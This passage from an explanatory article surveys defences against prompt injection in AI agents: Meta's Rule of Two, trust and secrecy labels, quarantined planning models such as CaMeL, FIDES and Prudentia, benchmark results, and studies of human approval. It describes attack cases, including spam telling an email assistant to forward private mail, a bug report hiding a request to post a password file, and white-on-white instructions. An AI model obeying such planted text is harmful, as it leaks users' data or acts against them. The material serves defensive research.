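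- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

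The agent that read the restaurant's newsletter had all three properties, because it could read strangers' email, see private messages and add events to a calendar. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer could stop this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar address.

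Meta also describes a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems with little human approval. The developer filters the agent's inputs by who wrote them, and people spend their time reviewing data that the filter may have blocked by mistake instead of reviewing the agent's actions.

Meta's rule draws on two earlier ideas. One is a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025). Programmers should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The other is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let an attacker steal data. Meta's rule also covers attacks that change or destroy something.

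Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted inputs and the power to change things "safe". He pointed out that this combination can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public web pages and edits a company's website could publish an attacker's false announcement.

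Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without that property can act freely, but only where its actions don't matter much, such as in an isolated test environment. On this reading, the company's website is a sensitive system, so the agent in the example has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram. This reading resolves the objection, but the rule then depends heavily on what developers count as sensitive, which is a judgement about harm.

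### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

The Rule of Two applies to an agent that *can* read untrusted text, even when it reads none. Labels on data allow a finer distinction, based on what the agent has actually read. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, proposed grading data and programs by *integrity*, or how far people can rely on them, so that unreliable data could not corrupt reliable data. In one version of his scheme, a program's grade fell to that of the least reliable data it had read.

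A year earlier, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning had published a general method for labelling data that comes from several sources. It ranks labels by how strictly they limit the use of data. A combination then gets the least strict label that is still at least as strict as each source's own. With only two integrity labels, 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, the rule is simple:

label of the result = the highest label among its inputs

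A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. Anything in a language model's *context*, the text it is currently working from, can influence what it writes. Once the model has read one untrusted email, the software has to treat everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted, including any request to use a tool. This is cautious, since many of those requests will have nothing to do with the email, but nobody can reliably tell which ones do.

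The software uses the labels before the agent takes a *consequential action*, one that changes something outside the conversation or sends data out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks. An action passes the first if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and any details that need to be trusted, such as the account receiving a payment, are trusted too. Data passes the second if everyone who will receive it already has permission to read it. An action that fails goes to a person for approval or does not happen.

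In the newsletter example, the user's request has the label 0 and the newsletter has the label 1, so the agent's context gets the label 1. Adding a calendar event requires a context labeled 0, so the software stops and asks the user to approve the Friday tasting, which the user presumably didn't ask for.

The second check needs secrecy labels, which can list who may read something. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives an example in which Alex's agent reads one email shared by Alex and Priya and another shared by Alex and Marco. Only Alex may read both, so the agent needs approval to send Marco a reply based on the two emails. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, he could have read both, and the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

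### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

With labels alone, an agent that opens one stranger's email needs approval for almost everything it does afterwards. In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this by having a planning model choose the actions without ever seeing untrusted text, while a *quarantined* model with no tools reads that text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Priya a summary of a supplier's latest message:

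1. The planning model fetches the message. The software stores the text and shows the model only a name for it, such as MESSAGE-1.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise MESSAGE-1. The software stores the answer as SUMMARY-1, also out of the planning model's sight.
3. The planning model asks the email tool to send SUMMARY-1 to Priya, and the software inserts the real text as the email goes out.

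If the supplier's message contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a strange summary. It cannot add a recipient or start another action. The planning model's context remains trusted, so the email can go out without approval. Priya could still receive a misleading summary.

Two designs from 2025 build on this idea. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This is very secure, but it rules out requests such as "do what the to-do list in this email says", because the agent must read the list to know what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, presents FIDES, which lets the planning model open hidden text when needed. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and later consequential actions need approval.

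In early tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, such designs reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the protected agents had to finish without human help, while the unprotected ones acted as if a person had approved everything they did.

### How many approvals labels save

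Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of human help. The *approval load* is the total number of approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes. The other measure is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. When *k* is zero, this is the share it completes without any approvals.

Suppose an agent tries four tasks. It completes two without approval and one with three approvals, and it fails the fourth. Its approval load is 3. It completes 50% of tasks with no approvals and 75% with up to three.

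The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The first needs approval for every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The second adds labels and asks only when an action fails a check. The third is FIDES. The fourth is Prudentia, the researchers' own design, which runs on top of FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. They ran each test five times and averaged the results:

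| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Approval load | Completed without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Approval of every consequential action | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| o3-mini | Labels | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | Approval of every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | Labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
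| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o3-mini, labels alone removed the need for a third of the human approvals without changing what the agent did, because no untrusted text could have influenced the actions being approved. Hiding text removed the need for many more.

OpenAI released both models in 2025, and newer ones now exist. The difference between the two is still encouraging, because Prudentia gained much more from the stronger model than FIDES did. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, compared with about three for every four tasks when a person approved every consequential action. FIDES did not improve in the same way, probably because its planning model isn't given the rules and opens hidden text unnecessarily.

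Weaker models can complete fewer tasks when text is hidden from them. GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks with ordinary approvals, 61.4% with Prudentia and 56.3% with FIDES. FIDES had the lowest approval load, at 7.8, partly because the measure ignores failed tasks. An agent can reduce its load by failing tasks that would have needed approval, so the load means little without the completion rate.

Prudentia also uses more computing than labels alone. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for labels alone. At the $2 per review assumed in earlier examples, saving one approval in every 40 tasks would cover an extra 5 cents per task.

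The researchers also used WASP, a test that plants instructions in simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit where agents work. They counted an attack as successful even if it only distracted the agent from its task. Across four models, 15% to 29% of attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. None succeeded against Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed an average of one to four per task. Prudentia completed more tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the other, because the planted text could not confuse it.

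WASP is close to the best case for this method because the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written. AgentDojo includes tasks that require reading such text, and even Prudentia still needed human approval there.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

When an agent has to act on untrusted text, a person can approve each action or vouch for the text. Kolluri and colleagues call the second option *endorsement*. The user reads the hidden text and confirms that it is trustworthy. The software then relabels it as trusted, and the agent can act on it freely.

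In their example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent opens the email without the user's endorsement, the agent's context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, that one decision covers all ten. At $2 per decision, the cost falls from $20 to $2, although reading a long email carefully may take more time than approving one action.

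Endorsement is wasted effort if no consequential action follows. In one test, the user asked for the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement because it only had to report what it found, and it finished without interrupting the user. The planning model has to predict which actions it will need before it opens the text, so it will sometimes choose wrongly between asking for endorsement and proceeding without it.

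The two options also fail differently. Suppose an attacker has added three harmful items to the list, and the user has a 50% chance of catching each harmful request or of noticing that something is wrong with the email. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| User's decision | Chance that at least one harmful action goes ahead | Chance that all three go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 87.5% | 12.5% |
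| Endorse the email | 50% | 50% |

Separate approvals are better when the attacker needs all three actions to succeed, but endorsement is better when any one of them would be a disaster. Real users would probably do better with separate approvals than the table suggests, because catching one harmful request should make them suspicious of the rest.

A user who endorses an email needs to see the same text that the model receives. If an email contains white text on a white background, the user may endorse an instruction they couldn't see. An endorsed email may also contain an instruction to follow a link. The software should label the linked page separately, since the user has not read it.

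For secrecy, Prudentia keeps a separate approval for each action that shares private information, with no similar shortcut. Whether an agent may share the information depends on who will receive it and why.

### What the labels do not cover

Kolluri and colleagues call the security of these designs provable, but the proof depends on correct labels. OpenClaw marked messages from strangers in a group chat as the user's own words. A label system that relied on that mark would have treated the attacker's instructions as trusted and let them through without human approval. The same could happen with the company database that began to store customers' delivery notes, if nobody changed its label.

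The designs also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the email would therefore count as trusted unless the software labels pasted text separately. An attacker who can alter a tool's description can send instructions to the planning model without passing any check.

The AgentDojo tests included no attacks and no real reviewers. The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that people would allow the harmless ones and stop the harmful ones. Labels can guarantee that an attacked agent asks for approval, but if people responded as they did to the ordinary prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, more than half of the attacks that reached them would still succeed.

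Labels do not catch the model's own mistakes either. If a user asks an agent to delete last year's drafts and the agent deletes this year's, the action passes the check because every input was trusted. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

Labels also don't protect users from their own actions. In the password example, the search found two emails, one from the company's support address and one from an AOL address with a similar name. The agent took the link from the first. If it had chosen the second, it could have shown the user a link that might have led to a fake login page, and no check would have stopped it, because showing text to the user does not count as a consequential action.

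### Labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Labels have begun to appear in products. On 20 May 2026 Microsoft announced that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and asks developers for feedback (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). According to the documentation, the feature is available only for the programming language Python, and a version for .NET, Microsoft's own platform, will follow.

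Microsoft's main example is an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker submits a report with a hidden request to read a password file and post its contents as a comment. The agent's software labels the report as untrusted. If the model follows the request, it can still open the password file, but the software labels the contents as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

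Developers can choose whether a failed check blocks the action or triggers a request for approval. They can also run the checks without enforcing them and use the log to see how often the software would have intervened. A company could then estimate how many approval requests to expect before turning enforcement on.

The default label matters because developers will forget to label some tools. In the announcement, output from an unlabelled tool was trusted and public by default, and whether a stricter default would be better was left as an open question. Microsoft now documents the default as untrusted and public. This change protects better against planted instructions but not against leaks. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, the check for private data will still treat those records as public.

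Microsoft lists other weaknesses. Once untrusted text is in the agent's context, everything that follows is treated as untrusted unless the developer removes the text, so a long session could produce many unnecessary approval requests. The approval prompt names the tool and the label that led to the request but explains little else. Microsoft has published no figures on how many developers use the feature or how it performs in their products.

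### Approval according to harm

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes during long tasks. It would base approval requirements on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relax them for agents that have proved reliable. Singapore's own framework for AI agents asks organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has ruled out in advance.

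Some companies already work this way. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should need a person's approval. Microsoft has therefore supported both approaches, which conflict less than they appear to.

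The main strength of basing approval on potential harm is that it covers ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent with entirely trusted instructions gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, a wrong payment costs $20,000, and a reviewer catches half the errors at a cost of $2 per review. Each review prevents an average loss of $10 (1/1,000 × 0.5 × $20,000), so it is worthwhile. A system that relied only on labels showing where data came from would skip the review because the instructions are trusted.

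For less serious actions, the source matters more. Suppose a bad comment on a website costs $100 to put right. At the same error rate, each review of a comment based on trusted instructions prevents an average loss of only 5 cents. If an attacker's text has reached the agent and is very likely to control the comment, a review prevents an average loss of nearly $50. A rule based only on harm would treat both comments alike, so it would either waste reviewers' time on the first or leave the second unreviewed.

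Requiring less human approval for reliable agents works well when the concern is mistakes, because an agent's past errors are a fair guide to its future ones. It is risky when the concern is attackers, who may wait until the agent's owner has stopped checking.

The label designs already depend on a judgement about harm, since somebody has to decide which actions are consequential. In WASP, Kolluri and colleagues applied the check to clicking and typing but not to scrolling or closing a tab. The label then determined whether a consequential action needed a person's approval. A company could also always require approval for a few actions, such as large payments and permanent deletion, whatever the labels are. People would then have to approve some actions that the labels alone would have let through, but only where a mistake would be harmful enough to justify it.

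### How people respond to approval requests

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified this *approval fatigue* as a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's data on real use are a little more encouraging, because experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. Some of them seem to replace routine approval with closer attention to the agent's actions.

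Labels should reduce reviewers' fatigue by removing approval requests that carry no risk of attack. With GPT-5, Prudentia cut the approval load by 86%. If one request in 1,000 came from an attack before, and all the removed requests were harmless, about one in 140 would afterwards. Reviewers would then have more reason to take each request seriously.

Asking for approval less often may have a drawback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill and awareness they need when something goes wrong. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and it does not measure how the number of approval requests affects people who supervise agents. But the argument also applies to labels, because a user who sees one request a week may have little idea what the agent has been doing. The paper recommends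 interfaces that help people regain that awareness, along with training and rotation for those who supervise agents at work.

Software professionals seem to judge an agent's requests mainly by the action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. The participants' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. These criteria are sensible, but a planted instruction can lead an agent to make a request that meets all of them, such as sending an ordinary-looking file to a familiar colleague.

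Rules that users write in advance may not work much better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had another model review the actions, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. Of the three methods, written rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead.

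Better information on the screen can improve these decisions. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt, with 20 people using each:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
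| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The log showed where a file had come from, which may well have helped, but it appeared together with the user's original restriction, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study also did not test a prompt that only labels the source as untrusted, which is closer to what Microsoft's software provides.

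The last version stated the consequence in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People were faster with it than with the log. They also approved fewer unsafe requests, but after adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the consequence statement.

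Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that traces where each file came from, without human reviewers. It detected 89% of the violations in their benchmark. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of attacks on one agent that ended in a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. When a user has already clearly forbidden something, such as sending raw invoice rows, it therefore makes more sense for the software to block the action than to ask a tired person to approve it.
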